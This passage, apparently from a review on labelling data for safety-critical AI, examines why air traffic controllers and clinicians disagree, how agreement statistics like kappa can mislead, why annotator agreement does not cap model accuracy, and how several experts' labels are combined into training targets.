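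The controllers in the original experiment also accepted more of the advice when they were busy, taking 75% of it in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure didn't fully evaluate what they were accepting. An expert who approves a label during a busy shift may therefore agree with it less than the record suggests.

### The same conflict, four times

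Westin and colleagues also measured consistency directly by giving 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, the same conflict four times among ten short scenarios. Two aircraft were flying at the same speed on perpendicular tracks, equally far from the crossing point, so neither was the obvious one to move. The experiment covers changes of mind within one session, not over months.

Whether a controller is consistent depends on what counts as the same solution. Westin and colleagues used four definitions:

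- the specific instruction, such as turning aircraft A to the right
- the number of aircraft moved, either one or both
- the resulting geometry, meaning which aircraft passes behind the other
- the manoeuvre, meaning whether the aircraft that the controller moves first goes in front of the other one or behind it

A controller might turn aircraft A to pass behind aircraft B, then later face the same geometry and choose the opposite manoeuvre, turning B to pass in front of A.

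Every controller was consistent in at least three of the four repetitions by at least one definition, and ten of the 14 were consistent in all four. Seven usually chose a manoeuvre that went behind, four usually chose one that went in front, and three split evenly between the two. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right.

These numbers are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear. Someone who chose between "in front" and "behind" by flipping a coin would give the same answer at least three times out of four 62.5% of the time, so about nine of the 14 controllers would seem consistent on the manoeuvre by luck alone. Eleven did, and the probability of at least eleven doing so by chance is about one in six.

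The ten perfect runs are harder to attribute to chance. If each of the four definitions were an independent coin flip, about 41% of people, or roughly six of the 14, would have a perfect run on at least one of them. So controllers probably have personal styles, but four repetitions are far too few to measure how stable each person's style is.

Controllers agree more about the general plan than about how to carry it out. Westin re-examined the manual solutions from Shannon and found one situation in which all 16 controllers consistently sent the same aircraft ahead of the other, but used 19 different combinations of aircraft, type of instruction and direction to do so. Only five controllers used the same combination in at least three of their four attempts.

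Datasets often use short lists of tactical actions, and experts can choose different actions from these lists to reach the same result. Suppose two controllers agree that drone A should cross before drone B. One labels A "accelerate" and B "hold", while the other labels A "hold" and B "decelerate". Both plans let A cross first, but a test with one answer key would mark one controller wrong on both labels. If a developer took A's label from the second controller and B's from the first, both drones would hold their speed and the conflict would remain.

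Labels from a questionnaire and labels from recorded actions would have favoured opposite solutions, even though they came from the same controllers. In the simulator, seven of the 14 consistently made aircraft A pass behind B, and only one did the reverse. When the researchers later showed them a still picture of the same conflict, four said they would send B behind A and nobody proposed sending A behind B.

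Some of these habits come from training. Westin cites earlier work that traced controllers' styles to their instructors. Other habits seem to reflect what controllers care about. Those who preferred to move one aircraft behind the other mentioned safety, efficiency and comfort, while those who preferred to turn both often said it was fairer and less intrusive. A developer who copies either group also copies its view of how to share a delay between two flights.

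Developers then have to decide whose style to copy. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes a later project that recorded 35 working controllers and trained a system on their behaviour. The paper's experiments compared advice based on the individual controller's own behaviour, the group's average behaviour and an optimised model.

### A label combines a belief and a value

In medicine, two experts can disagree about a label even if they have the same information, make no mistakes and agree on the probabilities. Suppose a clinician must decide whether to treat a patient as an emergency, and let p be the probability that the case is an emergency. Let C_miss measure how bad it is to miss an emergency, and C_false how bad it is to treat someone as an emergency unnecessarily. A correct decision counts as zero.

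If the clinician treats the patient as an emergency, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the decision is wrong only if there is no emergency. If the clinician doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Treating the patient as an emergency is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), so the rule is to treat as an emergency when

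p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing an emergency is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r), so it depends only on r.

Suppose two clinicians both estimate a 20% chance of an emergency. Clinician A thinks that missing an emergency is twice as bad as a false alarm, and clinician B thinks it is ten times as bad. The table counts a false alarm as one unit of harm.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
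|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Threshold | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected cost of treating as an emergency | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost of not doing so | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Label | Not an emergency | Emergency |

The two experts give opposite labels, and neither has made an error. More medical evidence would make them agree only if it moved their estimate above 33.3% or below 9.1%.

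Agreement can be just as misleading. If a third clinician uses A's ratio but thinks the chance of an emergency is 40%, they will choose the same label as B even though they disagree with B about both the facts and the costs. A split vote also doesn't measure risk. If half of a hospital's clinicians think like A and half like B, the vote will be 50–50 whether a patient's chance of an emergency is 10%, 20% or 30%.

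The rule is a simplification, because there are often more than two options and the harm from a missed case can vary from patient to patient. But any method of choosing between treatment and waiting depends on a judgement, stated or not, about how bad each mistake would be.

### Measuring the cost ratio

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used this rule to separate beliefs from values in language models. They began with an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. In that test, the service recommended emergency care in only 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The underlying model could have been bad at recognising emergencies, or it could have recognised them but put too much weight on avoiding false alarms.

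Yamin and colleagues tested six models from three developers, each at three reasoning settings. For every patient, they asked how likely the patient was to need emergency care, without mentioning decisions or the seriousness of errors. They separately asked what the patient should do. They then calculated how serious a missed emergency would have to be, relative to an unnecessary referral, to best explain each model's recommendations given its own probabilities. They also repeated the second question while stating in ordinary language how serious a miss was relative to an unnecessary referral, from 100 times as serious to one hundredth as serious.

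The models they highlight ranked patients by risk very well. They assigned a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. When no ratio was stated, however, the models behaved as though they used very different ratios from one another, and the implied ratio changed with a model's reasoning setting.

Stating a ratio for how serious a miss was compared with a false alarm usually moved the recommendations in the right direction. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the ratio closely, while Claude models adjusted too little. The smaller GPT model and the DeepSeek models barely responded with reasoning at its minimum or switched off. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, that a miss was five or ten times as serious as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by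 roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

This suggests that priorities explain much of the service's poor result, but not all. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, so changing the threshold could not have closed the whole gap. The researchers also could not access the version of the service used in the original test or its hidden instructions.

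The implied ratios also need some caution because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. If a model doubles every risk and refers patients whenever its stated probability passes 40%, its threshold appears to imply that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But the actual risk at that threshold is 20%, which corresponds to a ratio of 4 to 1.

The physicians' labels in this test contain a value judgement too. In 384 of the 960 original cases, physicians thought the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether that meant going to the emergency department now or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Yamin and colleagues left these cases out of their main analysis. When they counted them as emergencies and added a set of textbook cases, the models' ranking scores fell from 95–99% to 88–94%. The models hadn't changed, so part of what looks like diagnostic skill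 depends on which cases the people who write the test count as emergencies.

Yamin and colleagues put these questions only to models, but developers could put them to human annotators. Collecting a probability as well as a decision for each case seems an obvious step for any triage dataset. It would take annotators a little extra time and would help show whether a split vote came from different beliefs or different priorities.

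### Physicians who disagree and models that don't

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, studied cases in which values conflict more openly. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with the help of a language model, each with two medically reasonable options, and two physicians reviewed each dilemma. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which protects the patient but overrides their wishes.

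Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered all 50 cases. In 24 of the cases, neither option received more than 70% of the votes, and in the median case the physicians split about 18 to 7. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.244.

Chandak and colleagues then gave each case to 12 language models ten times. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians, and the correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005. The models usually mentioned values on both sides before choosing, so they weren't simply overlooking the conflict.

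However, this compares ten answers from one model with one answer from each of 25 people. A single physician might be just as consistent over ten attempts. Since each physician saw each case only once, the experiment also can't show how much of their disagreement reflects lasting differences in values. Given the results from Shannon, at least some of them would probably change their minds on a second reading.

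A model's consistency matters more when many people depend on it. Patients who distrust one doctor's priorities can seek a second opinion, but everyone who uses the same model is likely to get the same answer. Training on the majority label creates a similar problem, because a case that split the physicians 13 to 12 gets the same training target as one on which they all agreed.

Chandak and colleagues also tried to work out which values lay behind the choices. They marked each option as promoting, violating or neutral towards each of four principles of medical ethics: respect for the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. They then estimated the weights on these principles that best explained a person's or model's answers.

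As a group, the physicians put 43.7% of the weight on autonomy. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and xAI's Grok 4, put 6.1% to 12.8% on it, and their overall priorities differed more from the group's than those of 95% of individual physicians did. The other eight models fell within the physicians' range.

When eight physicians redid the value markings, pairs of them agreed on only 59%, mostly because they differed over whether a principle was relevant at all. The new markings changed which value seemed most important to six of the 12 models. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less, so Chandak and colleagues have stronger evidence about which models are unusual than about what any one model values most.

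### Labelling answers by the value they express

One way to handle disagreement over values is to label each answer by the value it expresses, as Hu and colleagues did in their triage scenarios. They chose six values after reading earlier research and interviewing triage experts. Of the 62 scenarios, 21 concern saving the most people and only three concern following protocol. The other four values are fairness, risk aversion, staying with current patients and moral desert, which means favouring patients who have behaved well.

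Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios. Each labelled the answers to their own scenarios, and at least one other researcher checked them. Hu and colleagues intended the link between answer and attribute to be obvious to anyone who knew the definitions. This makes the labels much less contentious than a verdict on whom to treat first, but it also makes the scenarios tidier than real cases, and most test only one attribute.

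*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software for comparing models on these scenarios. In its example, a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. A small Mistral model chose to treat the thief first when it had no instructions about values, but chose the other person when told to give weight to moral desert. Each answer is correct in this dataset for a different target.

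With no target in their instructions, three of the four general-purpose models tested scored exactly 50% on every attribute. This is largely because each scenario is scored twice, once with a high target for the attribute and once with a low one, so a model that gives the same answer both times is right once. With the target in their instructions, the four models averaged between 66% and 75%. Some individual scores are based on very few answers. For example, the 83.3% score on following protocol is five out of six.

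Somebody still has to choose the alignment target, and a hospital and its patients may want different ones. Labelling an answer with a value also presumes that the person chose it intentionally. If an exhausted medic treats the wrong patient by accident, labelling that choice as a low priority on saving the most people would record a mistake as a preference, and a model could then learn to reproduce it on request.

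## What annotator agreement measures, and whether it caps accuracy

Researchers who publish a labelled dataset usually report how often their annotators agreed. This figure limits how accurate the annotators themselves can have been. It is not the highest accuracy a model could reach, although many researchers treat it that way. Readers also tend to treat it as a measure of label quality, which is risky.

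### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases that two annotators label the same way. With more annotators, researchers usually average it over every pair. Percent agreement can be high even when annotators aren't paying attention. If nearly all traffic situations call for "hold", two people who answer "hold" every time will agree perfectly.

Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators, tries to subtract the agreement that would happen anyway:

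κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the fraction of items on which the two annotators agree. P_e is the fraction expected if both used each label as often as they did but assigned them at random. It equals the product of the two annotators' rates for each label, summed over all labels. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when P_o equals P_e, and negative when P_o is lower than P_e.

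Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for any number of annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who agree on a case, averaged over all cases. If five physicians split 4–1, six of the ten possible pairs agree, and if they split 3–2, four do. Chance agreement is calculated from all the annotators' pooled labels, by squaring each label's share of the total and adding up the squares.

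Pooling makes a difference when some annotators are more cautious than others. Suppose two nurses agree on 60 of 100 patients. If each marks 50 patients as urgent, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa are both 0.20. If the first marks 70 and the second 30, Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.20 but Cohen's rises to 0.31. In all 40 disagreements, the first nurse now chooses "urgent" and the second does not. So a consistent difference in caution, which may come from how each nurse weighs a missed emergency, can raise Cohen's kappa.

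Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement among annotators and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, James (2026) recommends alpha for its flexibility, since it works with any number of annotators and can handle missing labels. It can also give less weight to smaller disagreements, so that two nurses who choose triage levels 2 and 3 lower alpha less than two who choose 1 and 5. Weighted Cohen's kappa does the same.

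### One kappa, two very different pairs of raters

Suppose two air traffic controllers each label 100 drone situations, and each uses "hold" 85 times, "accelerate" 10 times and "decelerate" 5 times. Their answers could line up like this:

| | Second: hold | Second: accelerate | Second: decelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: hold | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| First: accelerate | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| First: decelerate | 5 | 0 | 0 |

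The two controllers agreed on 90 situations. Chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.735, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.735) / (1 − 0.735), or about 0.62. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also 0.62. But the controllers never both chose "decelerate" for the same situation. In every disagreement, one thought the drone had to slow down and the other thought it could carry on at the same speed.

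A second pair of annotators might agree on all five situations that call for slowing down and have all ten of their disagreements between "hold" and "accelerate". If they use each label as often as the first pair did, and also agree on 90 situations, their kappa is the same 0.62. Yet their labels may be very good for teaching a model when to slow down, while the first pair's are close to useless for this.

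Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable when one label dominates, makes the first pair look even better, at 0.88. Calculating kappa for one label at a time does help. With "hold" and "accelerate" merged into one category, the first pair's kappa for "decelerate" is −0.05 and the second pair's is 1. Printing the full table would help just as much, with no extra work for the researchers.

### Why "substantial agreement" means little

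In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed names for ranges of kappa. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They offered no evidence for these cut-offs, which remain popular, though James notes that researchers don't universally accept them. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from US court decisions labelled by a language model, reports a kappa of 0.85 in its human check, calls it "almost perfect" and cites this as validation of both the guidelines and the model.

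On this scale, the two controllers who never agree on when to slow down have "substantial" agreement.

The same word can also describe annotators of very different quality, because kappa depends on how common each label is. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of how language models handle Persian idioms, two native speakers judged each model's answers as correct, incorrect or made up. They agreed on 91.5% of GPT-4.1's answers, with a kappa of 0.84 ("almost perfect"), and on 94.0% of Qwen3-235B's, with a kappa of 0.58 ("moderate"). By the kappa formula, chance agreement was about 47% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for Qwen, presumably because most of Qwen's answers got the same label.

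Kappa also depends on the number of options. If two annotators are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong answers and all labels equally common, their kappa is 0.49 with two options, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten. Their agreement would be called "moderate" with two options and "substantial" with ten, although their accuracy is the same.

When a label is rare, a few cases can also change kappa a lot. If two nurses each flag two out of 100 patients as emergencies and choose the same two, kappa is 1. If they have one patient in common, it is 0.49, and if they have none, it is −0.02. Percent agreement only falls from 100 to 98 to 96. Even the controllers' kappa of 0.62 is imprecise. With 100 situations, its rough 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.84, or from about "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement.

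Researchers disagree about how to interpret high percent agreement with a low kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that when nearly every label is "no", as often happens in safety testing, kappa can be low even though judges usually agree. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) treats the same pattern as a real problem. It had three language models assess medical answers, and in one category they nearly always chose "false" but disagreed on which answers were the exceptions.

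The correct reading depends on whether the rare label matters. In safety-critical work it usually does, because the rare label is "decelerate" or "go to the emergency department now". When the rare label matters, a low kappa is a reason to look at the individual cases, and switching to a statistic that makes agreement look better would be a mistake.

Some fields use numerical agreement thresholds instead of words, commonly 0.8 for good labels and 0.67 for tolerable ones. *SemClinBr*, a labelled collection of Portuguese clinical notes, cites work by Reidsma and Carletta showing that models can sometimes learn well from labels below these thresholds, and that reaching 0.8 doesn't guarantee good performance.

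### The supposed ceiling

Many researchers believe that a model can't be more accurate than its annotators are consistent. The intuition is that if people agree on only 82% of cases, a model shouldn't be expected to do better. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), for example, describes its human annotations as "a clear upper bound on achievable performance".

Agreement between raters does not cap a model's accuracy, because a model can match each rater more often than the raters match each other. Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82% of the time. A perfect model disagrees with a rater only when that rater makes a mistake, so it matches each of them 90% of the time.

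Even an imperfect model can exceed the 82% "ceiling". If its accuracy is a, and its errors are independent of the raters', it matches each rater with probability 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a). This is above 82% whenever a is above 90%, that is, whenever the model is more accurate than the raters.

Shared errors, by contrast, can make a model look more accurate than it is. If both raters make the same errors on 10% of cases and are right on the rest, they always agree, and a model that copies them scores 100% against their labels while being wrong on 10% of cases. A perfect model would score 90%.

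Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched for the origin of the claim that annotator agreement caps machine performance. They found six papers that stated it outright, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either. Resnik and Lin were more careful than the others quoted, writing that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance", which is a claim about testing and much easier to defend.

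Boguslav and Cohen then collected counterexamples. In six papers they found 20 systems that scored higher than the annotators' agreement, on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting heart attacks from health records. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

Some of these comparisons may not be like for like, because kappa subtracts chance agreement, while F1, the usual score for the systems, doesn't. Boguslav and Cohen point out that kappa and F1 are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text. Chance agreement isn't close to zero when annotators choose between two answers.

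They also argue that the 20 cases aren't due to chance, because agreement and performance rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This is less convincing, since selecting only systems that beat the annotators creates some correlation. If you draw many pairs of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 and discard every pair in which the second is smaller, the remaining pairs have a correlation of 0.5. But one sound counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, and the arithmetic above already provides one.

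### Simulated annotators

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided the problem of mismatched scores by simulating annotators and judging everyone by the same measures. In their first experiment, each case is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Each of two simulated annotators independently answers "yes" with probability

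p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The probability of "yes" is 50% at x = 0 and 73% at x = 1. Each annotator labelled a different half of 1,000 training cases, and both labelled the same 100 test cases. Richie and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of "yes" from x, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

The annotators had an average F1 of 0.58 and a kappa of 0.16 against each other. The model scored higher against the annotators, with an F1 of 0.67 and a kappa of about 0.35, because it always gave the answer to which it assigned the higher probability, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one. At x = 1, for example, two annotators agree about 61% of the time, but a model that always answers "yes" matches each of them 73% of the time.

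Both annotators follow the same formula, so they could equally be one person labelling the test cases twice. This means intra-annotator agreement is not a ceiling on accuracy either. The two scores still had a correlation of 0.48 across runs, which Richie and colleagues suspect is partly why the ceiling seems so plausible.

Their second experiment is more realistic. It varies four things:

- how far apart the annotators' thresholds for "yes" are
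- how consistently each annotator answers
- how much the annotators rely on a second fact that the model never receives
- whether the model always gives its most likely answer or picks at random according to its probabilities

On average, the model did better in 46 of the 54 combinations, each of which was run 400 times. One of the 46 was a combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, in which the annotators had a respectable kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model lacked a fact of minor importance.

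In all eight combinations where the model scored below the annotators' agreement, it lacked a fact that the annotators used. In seven of them, it also picked its answers at random. In the eighth, it always gave its most likely answer, but the annotators were very consistent, had identical thresholds and gave the hidden fact half as much weight as the visible one.

That last case resembles a lot of safety-critical labelling. For example, the nurse who triaged the man with the burn had seen it, unlike the models. If two nurses who both see the patient agree with each other more often than the model agrees with them, the model is limited by missing information. Giving it a photograph might raise its score above the nurses' rate of agreement, even if that rate stayed the same.

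The model's lead grew as the annotators' thresholds moved apart. It learned a threshold between theirs, which put it closer to each of them than they were to each other. This is probably an improvement if the annotators are noisy but have the same goals. But if two clinicians weigh missed emergencies against false alarms differently, a model could agree with each of them more than they agree with each other by applying a trade-off that neither accepts.

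These simulations also have no correct answer other than the one annotators tend to choose. They show that a model can match annotators better than annotators match each other, but they don't test whether the annotators are right.

### What does limit a match with people

There is a ceiling on how often a model can match human labels, but it differs from the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Suppose a test marks the model against one randomly chosen annotator for each case. The model does best by always giving the most common answer, so the highest score it can expect is the share of annotators who choose that answer, averaged over all cases. In the median dilemma that Chandak and colleagues gave to 25 physicians, the vote split about 18 to 7. Two of those physicians chosen at random would agree 58% of the time, while a model that sided with the majority would match a random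 physician 72% of the time.

This limit is hard to measure with few annotators. If 70% of all physicians would choose an answer, a panel of three will be unanimous 37% of the time and split 2–1 otherwise. On average, the winning answer gets 79% of the panel's votes, so the limit looks nine points higher than it is. Any test that uses the panel's own votes to estimate how well a model could do will overstate how much the model could improve.

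*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows that the estimated ceiling on accuracy depends heavily on the statistical correction used. For texts labelled for emotion by about 3.4 people each, estimates of the unavoidable error with seven categories ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the method. The same classifier could therefore look far from the ceiling or already at it. After also allowing for annotators' slips, Inoshita claims only that at least about a third of a typical classifier's errors were unavoidable.

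Scores can be higher still if the target is the annotators' consensus, because combining labels removes some of their individual noise. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 images, with an average pairwise weighted kappa of 0.531. An AI judge scored 0.729 against their consensus, higher than any human pair. Against each person separately, it scored between 0.532 and 0.581, about what a fifth person might get.

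*SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of judging scientific figures, has a similar gap. In its best-known comparison, an AI system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of human raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. According to the paper, these percentages measure different things and don't show superhuman skill.

### Bounding accuracy without an answer key

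Agreement does limit the accuracy of the annotators. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, start from the fact that being right together is one way for two annotators to agree, so they must agree at least as often as they are both right. They then assume that annotators are positively correlated, meaning that one is at least as likely to be right when another is right. In that case, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

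average annotator accuracy ≤ √(mean agreement)

If a large group of annotators agrees 64% of the time on average, their average accuracy can't be much above 80%. This limit assumes that each case has one correct answer, so it doesn't apply to a dilemma in which physicians disagree about values. It can also fail if annotators have complementary skills, for example if one is good at heart problems but poor at injuries and another is good at injuries but poor at heart problems.

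The proof requires the mean to include each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. With two raters, this loosens the bound considerably. The pair who agree 82% of the time have a mean of 91% and a bound of 95.4%. Leaving out self-agreement gives 90.6%, very close to their true accuracy of 90%.

Xu and colleagues prefer this tighter version in practice, but it is an approximation. Suppose one annotator is always right on yes-or-no questions and another is right 60% of the time. They agree on 60% of cases. The square root of 60% is 77.5%, which is below their true average accuracy of 80%.

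They also give a lower bound on a model's true accuracy, which is its score against the human labels. The bound holds if the model doesn't copy too many human mistakes. Their condition is that where the human label is wrong, the model must be at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. With three or more options this isn't quite enough, because a model could repeat most of the annotators' mistakes while those mistakes were spread over several wrong answers. The bound does hold if, where the human label is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake.

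If the lower bound on a model's accuracy is above the upper bound on the annotators' accuracy, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator, even though nobody knows the right answers.

To test the method where the answers were known, Xu and colleagues generated pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes. Ten online workers named the most common of three colours in 100 pictures, and ten named the most common of five shapes in another 100. The workers were right 83.6% of the time on colour and 54.2% on shape. When one worker was right, another's accuracy rose to 85.0% on colour and 58.6% on shape, so their correctness was positively correlated, as the theory requires.

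Two image-recognition models, one trained on 512 pictures and one on 128, detected and counted the objects. When the workers' combined answer was wrong about colour, both models were always right. When it was wrong about shape, the models were right 89.5% and 57.9% of the time, respectively, so the second condition held too. With more than four workers on colour and more than six on shape, the stronger model's lower bound rose above the workers' upper bound, and the method correctly identified that model as better than the average worker.

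However, these models counted objects, so they were unlikely to repeat people's counting mistakes, whereas a model trained to reproduce people's answers would tend to learn their mistakes too. In the earlier example of two raters who share the same 10% of errors, a model that copied their answers exactly would have a "lower bound" of 100% and a true accuracy of 90%.

The same doubt affects the main real-world result. Xu and colleagues applied their bounds to a language-inference dataset with 10,000 test items. For each item, five people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators' average accuracy was at most 90.4%, or 87.9% by the tighter approximation. The model SemBERT matched the combined human labels 91.9% of the time, and Xu and colleagues reported more than 99.9% confidence that it beat the average annotator.

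That figure covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of test items, and it depends on both assumptions. Models on this benchmark are trained and tested on the same kind of labels, and Chew and colleagues found that errors in similar data cluster on particular items. If the combined label were wrong for 5% of items and SemBERT repeated all of those mistakes, its true accuracy would be 86.9%. The annotators' true average might also be lower, so SemBERT could still be ahead, but these numbers don't prove it.

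Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliable answers to check the assumptions. This seems essential for a model trained on human labels.

### Errors that agreement can't reveal

The same agreement rate can occur at many different levels of accuracy. Suppose the two raters who each slip 10% of the time have also learned the same wrong rule for a fifth of all cases. They still agree 82% of the time, because they slip as often as before, but each is now right only 74% of the time. Their answers alone would not distinguish them from the pair who are each right 90% of the time.

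Formulas that convert agreement into accuracy have to assume this problem away. *TripScore* (2025), a test of AI travel plans, found that pairs of human annotators agreed 71.69% of the time on three-way judgements. If r is an annotator's accuracy, and errors are independent and spread evenly over the two wrong answers, then

agreement = r² + (1 − r)² / 2

which gives an r of about 0.84. The same assumptions predict that all three annotators would agree about 59% of the time, and they did. This looks like good confirmation, but the prediction would come out the same if r measured how often annotators expressed a belief they all shared, whether or not it was true.

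More annotators of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would language models that tend to make the same mistakes. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of classified web pages, six people and several language models classified the same material. Each person had a higher average kappa with the models than with the other people. The models may be less noisy, as in the simulations, but they could also have learned the most common human mistakes.

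*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.17 between two human readers and 0.60 between two leading models from different companies. Five models each agreed weakly with a professional annotation team, with kappas between 0.17 and 0.26. The paper calls the agreement between the human readers a cap on everything, because no judge can be validated against a reference that doesn't exist. This is a sound objection to using those labels as a test, but it doesn't show whether the models or the readers were closer to the truth.

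Checking even a few labels against independently established answers can reveal errors that annotators agree on. If a tenth of unanimous labels are wrong, checking 30 of them at random will find at least one error about 96% of the time.

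## Combining several experts' judgements into one training target

Most training methods need one target for each example. When several experts have labelled the same case, developers have to combine their answers into one, and different ways of combining them can produce different targets.

### One chosen expert

The simplest way to get a single training target is to use only one expert's labels. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a test of software that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, scores the software against the labels of one consultant ophthalmologist with more than fifteen years of experience. Labels like these are cheap and follow one person's standards throughout. But developers have to assume this person is right, because they have no other labels that could reveal a mistake.

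Some researchers have another expert settle disagreements between graders. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, two optometrists graded each patient's photographs, and a senior retina specialist decided the cases where they disagreed. The specialist didn't review grades on which the optometrists agreed, so if both made the same mistake, it became the label.

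### Majority vote

Majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. It works well if they are usually right and their mistakes are independent. Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three raters each mislabel 10% of cases and their errors are independent, taking the majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If they are all wrong on the same cases, it stays at 10%. If half of each rater's errors are on cases that all three get wrong and the rest are independent, voting only reduces the error rate to about 5.8%, and adding more raters of the same kind can't bring it below 5%.

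With more than two options, there may be no majority. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* used the votes of three consultants on a five-point scale and excluded any eye that got three different grades. This probably removed some of the hardest cases, which a clinic would still have to deal with.

Voting can also go wrong when a decision has several parts. Suppose seven controllers resolve a conflict between aircraft A and B by changing the speed of one of them. Two slow B down, two speed B up, two speed A up and one slows A down. "Hold" is the most common label for both A (four of seven) and B (three of seven). If the developer takes a separate vote for each aircraft, both hold their speed and the conflict remains, although no controller chose this. Voting on whole plans avoids this problem, but here it would produce a three-way tie.

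### Eleven consultants and 60 patient records

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, examined training targets set by a single expert and by majority vote in intensive care. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital labelled the same 60 hourly patient records. Each record contained six numbers: the patient's adrenaline dose, noradrenaline dose, inhaled oxygen, blood oxygen, blood pressure and heart rate. The consultants rated each patient from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

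The researchers trained a separate classifier on each consultant's labels, using random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They then ran all 11 classifiers on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

Classifiers trained on different consultants' labels often rated the same patient differently. Pairwise Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.01 to 0.48, with a mean of 0.255. A hospital that trained a model on one consultant's labels could therefore get very different ratings from one that chose another. However, this kappa measures agreement between models rather than between consultants, and some of the disagreement may come from training each model on only 60 examples.

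The Bern data recorded what happened to the patients but contained no A to E ratings. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore counted A as a prediction that the patient would leave alive within the hour and E as a prediction that the patient would die within the hour. Answers of B, C or D always counted as wrong.

On this test, a model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 of 0.254. The researchers then kept only the consultants whose labels were "learnable", meaning that a classifier could reproduce them. They measured this by training a classifier on four fifths of a consultant's 60 labels and predicting the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every label. The F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority vote of the consultants who scored above 0.7 had an F1 of 0.438 on the Bern data, better than almost all of the single-consultant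 models.

This is a large improvement, but both scores are very poor. Half of the patients were alive when they left, so answering A for every patient would score 0.50.

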